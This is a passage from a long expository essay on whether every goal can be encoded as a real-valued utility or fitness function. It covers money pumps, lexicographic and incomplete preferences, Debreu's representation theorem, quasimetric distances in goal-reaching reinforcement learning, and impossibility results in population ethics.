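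Gustafsson replies that we can hold both standards. They never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser, and if someone's preferences force her to break one of them, that is a sign that those preferences are irrational. He adds that his argument needs only the weaker principle that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.

But whether she "could have kept" the ticket is open to the same dispute. She could have kept it for free only by turning down $1 million later, when she would have preferred to take it. Someone who thinks only the options still open matter can say that paying $20 was the best she could do, given what she knew about her later choice. Gustafsson's reply will mostly persuade people who already accept both standards.

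Another difficulty is how to describe the outcomes. Gustafsson discusses an example of Mark Machina's, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than give it to either. This violates independence, because a mixture of two equally good outcomes should be as good as each of them. A defender can restore the axiom by treating "Abigail gets the treat after a fair draw" and "Abigail gets the treat" as different outcomes.

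But if we can always split outcomes like this, the axioms rule out nothing. The academic could say that A with $20 less is a different outcome when she might have kept A for free, and her cycle would disappear too. Gustafsson accepts this point and proposes to limit the splitting by counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The axioms then have some content, but we need a view about what it is rational to care about before we can check whether an agent's preferences are coherent.

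Gustafsson also gives a money-pump argument for completeness, but it needs extra assumptions about unranked options. For continuity, he claims only an argument that is "almost" a money pump.

### Summarising preferences and containing a function

If an agent satisfies all four axioms, the theorem shows that a utility function summarises its preferences, but not that the agent contains or consults such a function. We worked out the number 0.6 from the preferences the thermostat owner described, and she may never have thought of it. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes such an agent as evaluating acts as if she were aiming to maximise expected utility.

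The café customer may just follow the rule "coffee if they have it, otherwise tea or cocoa, otherwise water". Nothing in his head has to correspond to 11/16, and 7/8 would have done equally well. An app that stores a score for each drink and orders the one with the highest score can make the same choices, but it works differently. If a programmer raises the stored score for water to 1, the app will order water every time. A customer who follows the rule has no stored score, so changing his choices means changing the rule.

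A summary can still be useful. The single number 0.6 is enough to rank all of the infinitely many lotteries over 20, 18 and 17 degrees. Dewey's function, by contrast, was no simpler than the behaviour it described. The simplification comes from the axioms, especially independence, so we get it only to the extent that the agent satisfies them.

### People who break the axioms

Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists have found many ways people depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. Their result concerns how one can express a goal, so evidence about behaviour doesn't directly bear on it.

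The reply works for mistakes. A chess player who overlooks a threat to her queen still wants to win. The academic who has just lost $60 might say she was confused and drop one of her three preferences.

It works less well when people stand by their preferences after thinking about them. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can between one and three. She prefers the sweeter cup when she can taste the difference and the one with less sugar when she can't. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. We could tell her to decide how much sweetness is worth to her, but until she does, she has no coherent goal that she could be pursuing badly.

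The woman with the lottery ticket might also understand how the money pump works and keep both preferences because certainty matters to her. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation, so by their definition her considered preferences over lotteries are her goal, however well or badly she pursues it. If the outcomes are amounts of money, that goal can't be encoded as the expected value of a utility function over those amounts.

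Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their result presumes that all goals "can be rationally expressed". Their reply defends the theorem against evidence of blunders but doesn't support this presumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to the view that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences, none of which is simply a matter of pursuing a goal badly: infinite or unbounded value, goods that we can't measure against each other, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion.

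Groups are an even harder case for the reply. Suppose three committee members rank three plans as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each member's preferences are coherent, but by two votes to one, the committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the committee settles everything by majority vote, it has no underlying coherent preference that the votes fail to express. We can say that the committee has a goal without a utility function, or that it has no goal at all. The second answer preserves the claim that every goal has a utility function, but only by making coherence part of the definition of a goal.

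## Rankings and metric spaces that defeat real-valued functions

The committee whose votes form a cycle has no utility function because its preferences aren't transitive. Some complete and transitive preferences don't have one either. The standard example is a lexicographic preference, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

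Suppose the manager of a chemical plant compares designs by safety and considers profit only to break a tie. Each design has a safety score and a profit score, which can be any numbers from 0 to 1. A design with a safety score of 0.7001 and a profit score of 0 beats one with a safety score of 0.7 and a profit score of 1. She can compare any two designs, and her preferences never form a cycle.

Giving safety a heavy weight doesn't reproduce this ranking. The function 1,000s + p gives 700.1 to the first design and 701 to the second, although the first should rank higher. A weight of a million would fix this pair but get others wrong, because some safety scores differ by less than a millionth.

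### Too few fractions

No other function works either. Suppose u were a utility function for the manager. At each safety level s, the manager prefers a design with a profit of 1 to a design with a profit of 0, so there is a gap between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). At any higher level t, the manager prefers even the design with no profit to everything at level s, so the whole gap for t lies above the gap for s, and no two gaps overlap.

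Every gap on the number line contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so picking one from each gap gives every safety level its own fraction. But there are more safety levels than fractions. We can list all the fractions by ordering the positive ones by the sum of their top and bottom numbers (1/1, 1/2, 2/1 and so on), with zero first and each negative fraction right after its positive counterpart. No list contains every number from 0 to 1, because we can always write a decimal that differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. (Using only the digits 4 and 5 avoids numbers with two decimal forms, such as 0.5, which is also 0.4999...) So u can't exist.

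*Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (Bosi and Estevan, 2024) gives essentially the same ranking as a well-known example that has no utility function. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites such rankings to argue against the view that maximising a single number is enough to account for all intelligence.

### When safety comes in steps

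The proof fails if safety comes in whole numbers, because each safety level can then have its own fraction. If profit is also at least 0 and below 1, s + p is an ordinal encoding, since one more step of safety always outweighs any profit. For example, safety 3 with profit 0.9 scores 3.9, while safety 4 with no profit scores 4.

The function fails again if the manager also puts safety first when she compares lotteries, looking at average safety and using average profit only as a tie-break. Take three designs:

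- A has safety 4 and profit 0.
- B has safety 3 and profit 0.9.
- C has safety 3 and profit 0.

She prefers A to B and B to C. A lottery that gives A with probability q and otherwise C has an average safety of 3 + q. She prefers this lottery to B if q is above zero, however small, but prefers B if q is zero, because the lottery is then just C. No mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, so her preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, and no function on designs can encode them as expected utility. For example, the function s + p gives a coin flip between A and C an average of 3.5, which is less than B's 3.9, even though she prefers the coin flip.

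Another manager could rank the designs the same way but accept small risks to safety for profit. Then s + p might encode his preferences as an expected-utility function.

### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gerard Debreu proved that a ranking of riskless outcomes has a continuous utility function if the outcomes form a separable metric space and the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. A metric space is separable if it contains a countable set that comes arbitrarily close to every point. The plane is separable because the points whose coordinates are both rational form such a set.

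Preferences are continuous in this sense if they survive taking limits. When a sequence of options closes in on x, and each of them is at least as good as y, x must be at least as good as y too, and the same must hold for "at most as good as". (This is a different condition from the continuity axiom for lotteries.)

The plant manager's preferences are not continuous. The manager prefers designs with no profit and safety scores of 0.8, 0.71, 0.701 and so on to a design with safety 0.7 and profit 0.5. Those designs converge to one with safety 0.7 and no profit, which the manager ranks below the design with profit 0.5.

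Separability helps because we can adapt the recipe for ranking a countable list, which gave option number k a weight of 1/2^k, by giving the weights to regions instead of options. Around each point of the countable set, we draw every ball (all the points within a given distance of the centre) whose radius is a fraction. There are countably many of these balls, so we can number them and give ball k a weight of 1/2^k. The utility of x is the sum of the weights of all balls that contain only options worse than x.

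If x beats y, every ball that counts towards y also counts towards x. Because the preferences are continuous, all options close enough to y also lose to x, so some small ball that contains y counts towards x. That ball doesn't count towards y, because y isn't worse than itself. So x has the higher utility. (Making the utility function continuous as well takes more work.)

*On the notion of measurable utility* (2023) states Samuel Eilenberg's version of the theorem, which also requires the space to be connected (roughly, all in one piece). Debreu's version for metric spaces doesn't require this. It covers any continuous ranking of temperatures, positions or finite lists of measurements, which includes most goals an engineer would write down.

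### Spaces where continuity isn't enough

Separability is essential to the theorem. Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso prove in *On Non Representable Preferences* (1993) that every non-separable metric space has a continuous ranking that no utility function represents. Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso followed this working paper with a journal article, *On the existence of continuous preference orderings without utility representations* (1995).

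The space of investments that pay between 0 and 1 every year forever is non-separable if the distance between two investments is the largest difference between their payoffs in any one year. Uncountably many payoff streams consist only of 0s and 1s, by the same argument that shows no list contains every decimal. Any two of these streams differ by 1 in some year, so they are 1 apart. No stream can therefore be within 0.4 of two of them, so a countable set of streams can come that close to only countably many.

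The proof of the theorem uses the same feature. Any non-separable metric space contains uncountably many points that are all at least some fixed distance apart. Arias de Reyna and colleagues centre a small ball on each of these points so that no two balls overlap. They rank all options outside the balls as equally bad, and options inside a ball as steadily better towards its centre.

The hills have different heights, measured on a scale called the long line. There are uncountably many of these heights, and each has a next height up. Only countably many lie below any given height, so the climb up any single hill looks like an ordinary stretch of the number line, and the ranking never jumps. But a utility function would need a gap between its values for each height and the next. Each gap would contain a different fraction, and there are only countably many fractions.

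This ranking is artificial. Applied to the investments, it would assign heights to streams arbitrarily, and no investor would care about it. Many other goals on non-separable spaces can still be encoded as fitness functions. For example, if an investor wants to get as close as possible to a favourite stream, the negative of the distance to that stream is a fitness function.

The plant manager is a more natural example. Suppose two designs with different safety scores are always 1 apart, while two with the same score are as far apart as their profits. This is a metric, and her preferences are continuous under it, because a sequence of designs can approach a target only if it eventually matches the target's safety score exactly. The space isn't separable, since it has uncountably many safety levels that are all 1 apart. Bosi and Estevan use an equivalent notion of nearness to make the ranking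 continuous, but it still has no utility function.

We can also make the space of investments separable by weighting a difference in year n by 1/2^n when we measure distance. Streams of fractions that are 0 after some year then come arbitrarily close to every stream, so Debreu's theorem applies. But fewer rankings are continuous under this distance, because even an enormous change in the distant future moves a stream only a short distance.

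### What a freely chosen distance adds

The discrete metric puts every two different points at distance 1, which gives what O'Callaghan (2015), in *Axioms for parametric continuity of utility when the topology is coarse*, calls a discrete space. Every ranking is continuous under this metric, because a sequence converges to a point only if it eventually stays there.

The plant manager's ranking is therefore continuous under the discrete metric, although it has no utility function under that metric or any other. The definition of a utility function doesn't mention distance, so a metric can help us prove that one exists but doesn't affect whether it does.

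If a goal does have a fitness function, and one option is best, we can use a freely chosen distance to put the goal in the same form as the thermostat's. Let f be the fitness function and b the best point. Choose a small positive number c and define

d(x, y) = |f(x) − f(y)| + c if x and y are different points

d(x, x) = 0

This distance is the same in both directions and is zero only between a point and itself. It also obeys the triangle inequality, because a detour through a third point can't reduce the total change in f and it adds c twice instead of once. For any point x other than b,

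−d(x, b) = f(x) − f(b) − c

Since f(b) and c are constants, the negative of the distance to b ranks these points exactly as f does. The point b gets 0, the highest value. So any goal with a fitness function and a single best option amounts to getting as close as possible to a target.

For example, the café customer who likes coffee best has utilities of 11/16 for coffee, 1/8 each for tea and cocoa, and 0 for water. If c is 1/16, tea and cocoa are each 10/16 from coffee and water is 12/16 from it, so he always wants the available drink closest to coffee.

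The constant c keeps the distance between tea and cocoa above zero even though he likes them equally. It also gives coffee a small bonus, which could change how he ranks lotteries. If no two options tie, we can leave c out. The negative of the distance to the target then equals f minus a constant, so it ranks lotteries as f does. If several options tie for best, we can use the distance to the nearest of them. Someone who always prefers a longer walk has no best option, and so no target.

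All of this is trivial, because we built the distance from the preferences. Two drinks are close when the customer likes them about equally, so saying that he wants to get close to coffee adds no information beyond f.

### Distances fixed by the cost of travel

The claim that a goal amounts to closeness has more content if something other than the goal fixes the distance in advance. One natural choice is the minimum cost of getting from one state to another, which obeys the triangle inequality. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A space of goals* that going through a third state can't cost less than this minimum, because the minimum already takes such routes into account.

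But the effort required often depends on the direction, as with heating and cooling a room. Getting down a cliff might take one step and getting back up ten. Archer and colleagues mention friction and ratchets, and *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022) mentions wind and gravity. A quasimetric is a distance that may differ between the two directions but otherwise behaves like a metric.

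For a single goal, this makes no difference. If the goal is the top of the cliff, we can let f be minus the cost of reaching it and construct a symmetric distance as above. The difficulty appears when the same distance must be used for several goals. Suppose a bus runs in a one-way loop from the library to the station, to the market, and back to the library, taking ten minutes for each leg.

- For someone going to the station, the library is a better starting point than the market (10 minutes against 20).
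- For someone going to the market, the station is better than the library.
- For someone going to the library, the market is better than the station.

If a symmetric distance matched all three rankings, the library–station distance would be shorter than station–market by the first ranking, station–market shorter than library–market by the second, and library–market shorter than library–station by the third. These inequalities cannot all hold, so no metric on these three stops can encode all three goals as closeness, even if it only has to reproduce the rankings.

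Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that, with one fixed goal, the best achievable score can be any function of the starting state. When all goals are taken together, the possible tables of best scores, with their signs reversed, are exactly the quasimetrics.

They use this to train machines with a program that pushes every pair of states as far apart as it can, but never lets the distance for a single observed move exceed that move's cost. Similarly, two objects joined by several chains can be pulled only as far apart as the shortest chain allows. The distance between two states therefore equals the cost of the lowest-cost route between them.

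Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must reach the top of a hill, where gravity and speed make the costs very asymmetric. They divided the car's positions and speeds into a 160 by 160 grid to compute the true costs, and trained several methods on data from random driving. Only their quasimetric method recovered the true costs accurately both for a single goal and for many. The methods that failed included a version with the same training objective but a symmetric distance. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) also lists symmetric distances as a limitation of earlier work. Quasimetric methods have had trouble when actions have random results, a problem that *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) tries to solve.

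Even when costs are the same in both directions, they may differ greatly from distances on a map. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, describe a vehicle that can turn and roll but can't slide sideways. It can still shift sideways by turning, rolling forward, turning back and reversing. In their simplified model, this moves it τ²/16 sideways in time τ, so a shift four times as large takes only twice as long.

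When the effort of moving between two states depends on the direction, this rules out only the narrower idea that every goal is closeness to a target under one fixed metric. Each goal still has a fitness function, which can assign every state a real number equal to the negative of the effort needed to reach the goal from there.

### The Archimedean trap

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, raises a different objection, which needs only countably many options. It uses the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which is that enough steps of any fixed positive size, however small, will pass any given number.

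One of his examples is a robot surgeon that could carry out any of an endless series of bad procedures. Each is significantly worse than the one before, but all are significantly better than killing the patient. Suppose the designer wants rewards to differ by at least 1 whenever two outcomes differ significantly. If killing the patient scores −1,000,000 and the first procedure scores −1, the millionth procedure scores −1,000,000 or less, which makes it at least as bad as killing the patient. A bigger penalty for death, or a minimum difference smaller than 1, only moves the problem to a later procedure.

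Alexander also gives examples from mathematics for anyone who doubts that medicine works like this. In the series of programs that take n, n², n³ and so on steps for an input of size n, each is significantly slower in the long run than the one before, and a program that takes 2^n steps is significantly slower than all of them. He argues that a machine with general intelligence could at least attempt tasks with this structure, and concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not produce such a machine.

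The mathematics is right, but it assumes that significant differences have a minimum size. If we only need the right order, we can score the procedures −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on, and killing the patient −2. Alexander recognises that such scores are possible but points out that the differences between later procedures shrink to almost nothing. So the goal still has an ordinal encoding, and the trap is a problem only for those who think the size of the differences is part of the goal.

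The size of a reward does matter to an agent that adds up its rewards. In another of Alexander's examples, a red button always gives a reward of 1, while a blue button gives an infinite reward on presses number 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on other presses. If a designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the blue button is the better choice at first. But after press 1,048,576, the agent needs another 1,048,576 presses to get the next 1,000,000, and the same number of presses on the red button would give it 1,048,576. The designer could make the blue reward grow with the waiting time, but Alexander replies that this just writes the right answer into the reward function, which works only when the designer already understands the environment completely.

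His conclusion about general intelligence is much less secure than the theorem, because a system can attempt a task even if its rewards don't reflect the full ordering of the possible results. A student can likewise learn about infinite sets while being marked out of 100.

### Other kinds of numbers

One solution is to give each option a list of numbers and compare the lists entry by entry. The plant manager's list is safety followed by profit. In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences over lotteries that satisfy all the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms except continuity have a utility function whose values are lists of this kind. For lotteries, we average each entry separately and compare the averages in order.

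Vamplew and colleagues favour lists of rewards more broadly, partly because maximising a weighted sum can rule out good compromises. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always gets 4, and at least one of the others gets 5 or more. An agent that prefers the third plan therefore can't be maximising a weighted sum. But it could be maximising the lower of the two scores, which is also a single number, so this example is weaker than the lexicographic one.

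Alexander discusses number systems that contain infinite and infinitely small quantities. In the simplest, a number might be −2/ε + 5, where 1/ε is larger than any real number. We compare two such numbers by their largest units first and use smaller units only to break ties. If killing the patient scores −1/ε, the procedures can score −1, −2, −3 and so on forever without reaching it.

He argues that even these numbers are too few for some tasks. He also argues that the surreal numbers, a far larger system, are the most promising replacement, though he hesitates to call them practical. Another option he suggests is to drop numbers and tell the agent which of two actions is better.

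These repairs keep a single scale but no longer use real numbers, so the objection to real-valued functions stands. Without some limit on what counts as a scale, the claim that every complete and transitive ranking has one is trivial, because the ranking's own levels form a scale.

Infinite penalties also rule out risks that most people would accept. A surgeon who ranked death infinitely below pain would refuse any painkiller that added even a one-in-a-billion chance of death, however much the patient was suffering. Few people would want this surgeon, even among those who say that a surgeon should avoid killing a patient no matter what.

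### The reply from finite agents

Defenders of fitness functions can reply that no real agent distinguishes infinitely many options. Sensors have limited precision, memories fill up, and, as Archer and colleagues say, agents have finite cognitive resources. If the plant manager can only measure safety in thousandths and profit in whole dollars below a million, then

u = 1,000,000 × (safety in thousandths) + (profit in dollars)

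ranks all the designs she can tell apart. The recipe for countable lists covers any other complete and transitive ranking of this kind.

This reply defeats the lexicographic argument on the plane and the theorem about non-separable spaces. Both need uncountably many options, so the reply would still work if it allowed countably many. It also defeats Alexander's argument about the surgeon, because if there are finitely many procedures, each valued 1 lower than the last, killing the patient can be given a lower value than all of them.

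The failure of the continuity axiom is harder to dismiss, because it needs only designs A, B and C and arbitrarily small probabilities. Defenders can say that probabilities are limited too. Suppose the manager considers only lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of one in a million. If safety s is always a whole number, any two lotteries that differ in average safety differ by at least a millionth. If profit p is also always below 1, the average of 1,000,000s + p ranks all the lotteries as she does.

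But that function depends on how finely she can distinguish probabilities. If she learned to think about chances of one in a billion, the function would start to produce wrong rankings, and she would need a new one even though her goal hadn't changed. The blue button has the same effect, because any fixed finite reward works for a while and then fails. So the reply shows only that a fitness function can match all the rankings an agent can make at a given level of precision, not that it captures the goal.

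The reply also doesn't address goals that cannot be encoded even when there are only a few options. Preferences can form a cycle with as few as three options, and the bus route that no symmetric distance fits also needs only three. A goal can leave options unranked with as few as two.

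## Goals that leave some options unranked

A music teacher has offers from two schools. Job A pays well but takes up most of her evenings, while job B pays badly but leaves them free. She has read both contracts carefully and still prefers neither. If we score each job for pay and then free time, A gets (3, 1) and B gets (0, 3).

She doesn't find the two jobs equally good but leaves them unranked, so giving them the same number would be a mistake. We can show this by making one of them slightly worse. Suppose the first school lowers its offer to A−, which scores (2, 0). She prefers A to A−. If she found A and B equally good, she would also have to prefer B to A−, but she still can't decide between those two. This is known as the small-improvement test because philosophers often start with A− and B and improve A− instead.

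In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley contrasts choosing between two pots of ten dollars each with choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to one pot settles the first choice, but someone torn between the egg and the album may stay torn if the egg comes with a dollar.

No utility function can represent the teacher's preferences. It would have to give A a higher number than A−, because she prefers A. B's number would then have to be below A's, above A−'s, or both, so the function would rank B against at least one job that she doesn't rank it against.

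Gaps that this test misses do less damage. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) consider finite lists of options without cycles of preference. We can give unranked options the same number and still get every preference right, as long as no option is unranked with two others, one of which is better than the other. If the list contained only jobs A and B, for instance, giving both a 5 would contradict none of the teacher's preferences, although it would wrongly imply that she finds the jobs equally good.

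In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann follows von Neumann and Morgenstern but doesn't assume completeness, the axiom that people can rank any two options. He called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He found it hard to accept even as a standard of rationality, because he saw no reason why a rational person should have a view about highly hypothetical choices that she will never face.

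The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks we can compare options like the two jobs, but that neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls them "on a par". Such options are no easier to represent with a fitness function than options that can't be compared.

### A set of functions that must agree

The nearest thing to a utility function for the teacher is a set of them. Let one function give each job its pay score and another its free-time score:

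| Job | Pay | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A− | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |

One job is at least as good as another if and only if it scores at least as high on both functions. A is therefore better than A−, while B is unranked relative to either A or A−.

Suppose instead that she is willing to average the two scores but isn't sure how much weight pay deserves. If she can only narrow the weight to between 30% and 70%, every gap remains, because B has the highest average at 30% and the lowest at 70%. If she can narrow it to between 45% and 55%, the gaps disappear, because A beats B and B beats A− at every weight in that range. Preferences can therefore be more or less incomplete, and *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes ways to measure the difference.

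Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that sets of utility functions like these can represent a broad class of preferences. Their theorem covers lotteries over a compact metric space, such as the temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees inclusive. Suppose an agent's preferences over these lotteries are transitive, satisfy independence and are preserved under limits. Then there is a set of continuous utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the preferences are also complete, a single function is enough.

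This partly supports the claim that every goal can be encoded as a fitness function. The encoding still uses real-valued functions on a metric space, but it needs several of them, and one option counts as at least as good as another only if every function scores it at least as high.

In a 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann says that one of his original theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version of his continuity assumption. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* finds that a standard continuity condition guarantees a set of functions that represents the preferences when the space has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

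One of the functions can also give two options the same number even when one option is better. A job that scores (3, 2) is better than A, yet the pay function gives both a 3. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok allow such ties. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) identifies which preferences can be represented by a set of functions that all give the better option a higher number.

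Averaging can make the teacher prefer one lottery to another even if she would have no preference between their results. Suppose somebody tosses a coin and then puts contracts into two envelopes. On heads, the left envelope gets A− and the right one gets B. On tails, the left gets B and the right gets A. In either case, the teacher doesn't rank the two contracts against each other. But the left envelope averages (1, 1.5) and the right one averages (1.5, 2), so the right one is better on both functions.

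*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she should prefer the right envelope, because it offers the same chance of B and replaces a chance of A− with an equal chance of A. The paper rejects the rival view that she may lack a preference because neither envelope can contain a contract she likes less than the one in the other envelope.

### The money pump against gaps

Suppose the teacher holds A, and a recruiter offers to swap it for B, and then B for A−. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both. She would then hold A−, although she could have kept A. Chang suggested this scheme in 1997.

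The recruiter's scheme is weaker than the pump against cyclic preferences, where the academic preferred each new contract to the one she gave up. Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument as one that shows that people with certain preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free. The recruiter's scheme shows only that the teacher might pay. To show that she would, we need an assumption about how she chooses between unranked jobs.

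Thornley points out that she can protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A for B, she refuses A−. Refusing doesn't leave her worse off by her own preferences, because she doesn't prefer A− to B.

The rule never makes her take something she likes less if she knows the offers in advance and thinks ahead. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because it is worse than X. She would mind only if she preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, so turning down X could only have led to something worse, and she would have kept X if she had foreseen this. If she didn't know the offers, we can blame her loss on ignorance rather than on her preferences.

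Thornley's paper disputes the broader claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one. He examines the theorems cited for this claim and finds that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't cover such strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes complete preferences. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can resist those too.

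The drawback of this rule is that the teacher's choices no longer depend only on the jobs in front of her. She must also remember which jobs she has turned down. If she has turned down A, she must refuse to swap B for A−, but if nobody ever offered her A, she may accept.

Sami Petersen (2023) proves more general results for a similar rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. At each point, the agent considers the plans that its preferences now permit and rules out any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. It may follow any plan that remains. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and Petersen extends the result to decisions that involve chance. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference.

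### Whether it pays to fill the gaps

Wentworth once proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences should swap only for something it prefers, and he used this policy to argue that such preferences are harmless. But the policy can make an agent pass up gains. Suppose the teacher holds A−, and can swap it for B and later swap B for A. She refuses B because she doesn't prefer it to A−, so she never gets A, which she does prefer. Wentworth later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* argues against incomplete preferences.

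In the main example, Wentworth and Lorell share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least and Lorell likes it most. They get a few random offers to exchange their pizza, and either of them can veto any exchange. Wentworth vetoes going from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes going from anchovy to pepperoni.

They would both do better with a contract. Each gives up his veto with a certain probability, and they set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, pepperoni more often, and mushroom less often.

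The same method works for the jobs. Suppose that of 150 teachers with the same preferences, 100 hold A− and can swap it only for B, while the other 50 hold B and can swap it only for A. If they swap only for jobs they prefer, nobody moves, and the average score is (1.33, 1).

Now suppose they all agree, before knowing which group they will be in, to accept any swap from B to A and to toss a coin over any swap from A− to B. About fifty teachers move from A− to B, and fifty move from B to A. The number holding B stays the same, but fifty now hold A and fifty still hold A−. The average rises to (1.67, 1.33), which is better on both functions.

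Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them until a single utility function describes what they do. They acknowledge that this assumes the parties can bind themselves to a contract, share the same beliefs about which offers will come, and are far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade. If they were far-sighted when trading, they might accept a mushroom pizza they don't want because a vegetarian will give them sausage for it, and the value of each pizza would then depend on the time left and on what they learn. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination is realistic when someone or something else, such as a designer or evolution, does the planning.

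However, that defence changes the conclusion. A teacher who plans ahead can see that refusing every swap is worse on both functions than the plan with the coin, so she rejects that course without changing her preferences. A teacher who doesn't plan ahead misses the gain without noticing, so she has no reason to change them either. Only a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent still has an incentive to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, and the designer may have reasons to leave them, as in some proposals for AI systems that let people shut them down.

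The gaps in the preferences of a teacher who plans ahead may not matter, because she can act exactly like someone who has none. Once she has ruled out refusing every swap, she can still accept every swap, which averages (1, 2.33), or accept only swaps from B to A, which averages (2.33, 0.33). Neither plan is better on both functions, so her preferences don't decide between them. Yet if she follows the first plan, she acts exactly like someone who prefers A to B and B to A−, and if she follows the second, she acts like someone who prefers A to A− and A− to B.

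Petersen replies that we shouldn't confuse what an agent does with what its preferences require. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have set off the other way without going against any preference. In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the agent still behaves as if its preferences were complete once it picks a plan, and that for purposes such as AI shutdown the behaviour is what he cares about.

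Wentworth is right that once an agent has picked a plan, a complete ranking will predict its choices. But that ranking isn't the agent's goal, because the agent could have picked another plan under the same goal, and a different ranking would then have predicted its choices.

Petersen also considers options that the agent didn't foresee. If the agent refuses anything worse than what it has turned down, its past choices might gradually fill all the gaps in its ranking. Petersen proves, for cases without chance events, that this doesn't happen if later decisions involve only the original options. New options can fill some gaps, but not all, if the options divide into classes and the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. The choice between the best options of each class then always stays open.

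That condition is hard to meet. A job that scores (0, 0) is worse than both A and B, so the teacher can compare it with each of them even though she can't compare A with B. With that job included, her options no longer divide in this way. A weaker result still applies to her. The choice between unranked options stays open as long as no other option is better than any of them.

### Rankings of whole populations

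The teacher might make up her mind one day, but Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that some goals have gaps because no complete ranking of the options fits what we believe about them. His evidence comes from population ethics, the study of how good it is for different numbers of people to exist with different levels of welfare.

One of his examples is a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which we can illustrate with four worlds:

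| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people with superb lives, at welfare level 100 |
| 2 | The same 1,000 people at level 101, and a huge crowd at level 1 |
| 3 | As many people as in world 2, all at level 2 |
| 4 | As many people as in world 3, all at level 3 |

Lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living. Four principles, each of which many people find compelling, rank the worlds as follows:

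- World 2 is at least as good as world 1, because making everyone happier and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
- World 3 is at least as good as world 2 if the crowd is large enough, because equality at a slightly higher level than the crowd's makes up for what a few people lose.
- World 4 is better than world 3, because it has the same number of people and all of them are happier.
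- World 1 is at least as good as world 4, because some population with superb lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

The rankings form a cycle, so no utility function can satisfy all four principles. Eckersley argues that learning the function from human feedback doesn't help, because people's answers will contain the same conflict.

He suggests leaving some pairs of worlds unranked, and proves that leaving just one pair unranked never removes the cycle. If we leave only worlds 1 and 4 unranked against each other, the first three principles still imply, by transitivity, that world 4 is better than world 1. If we also leave worlds 2 and 3 unranked against each other, there is no cycle.

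His other suggestion is to assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. For a cycle of n steps, that chance is at least 1/n.

In this second suggestion, every ranking is complete, so there are no gaps in the same sense. If each ranking came with utilities on a common scale, we could average those utilities into a single utility function, but rankings alone don't provide such a scale.

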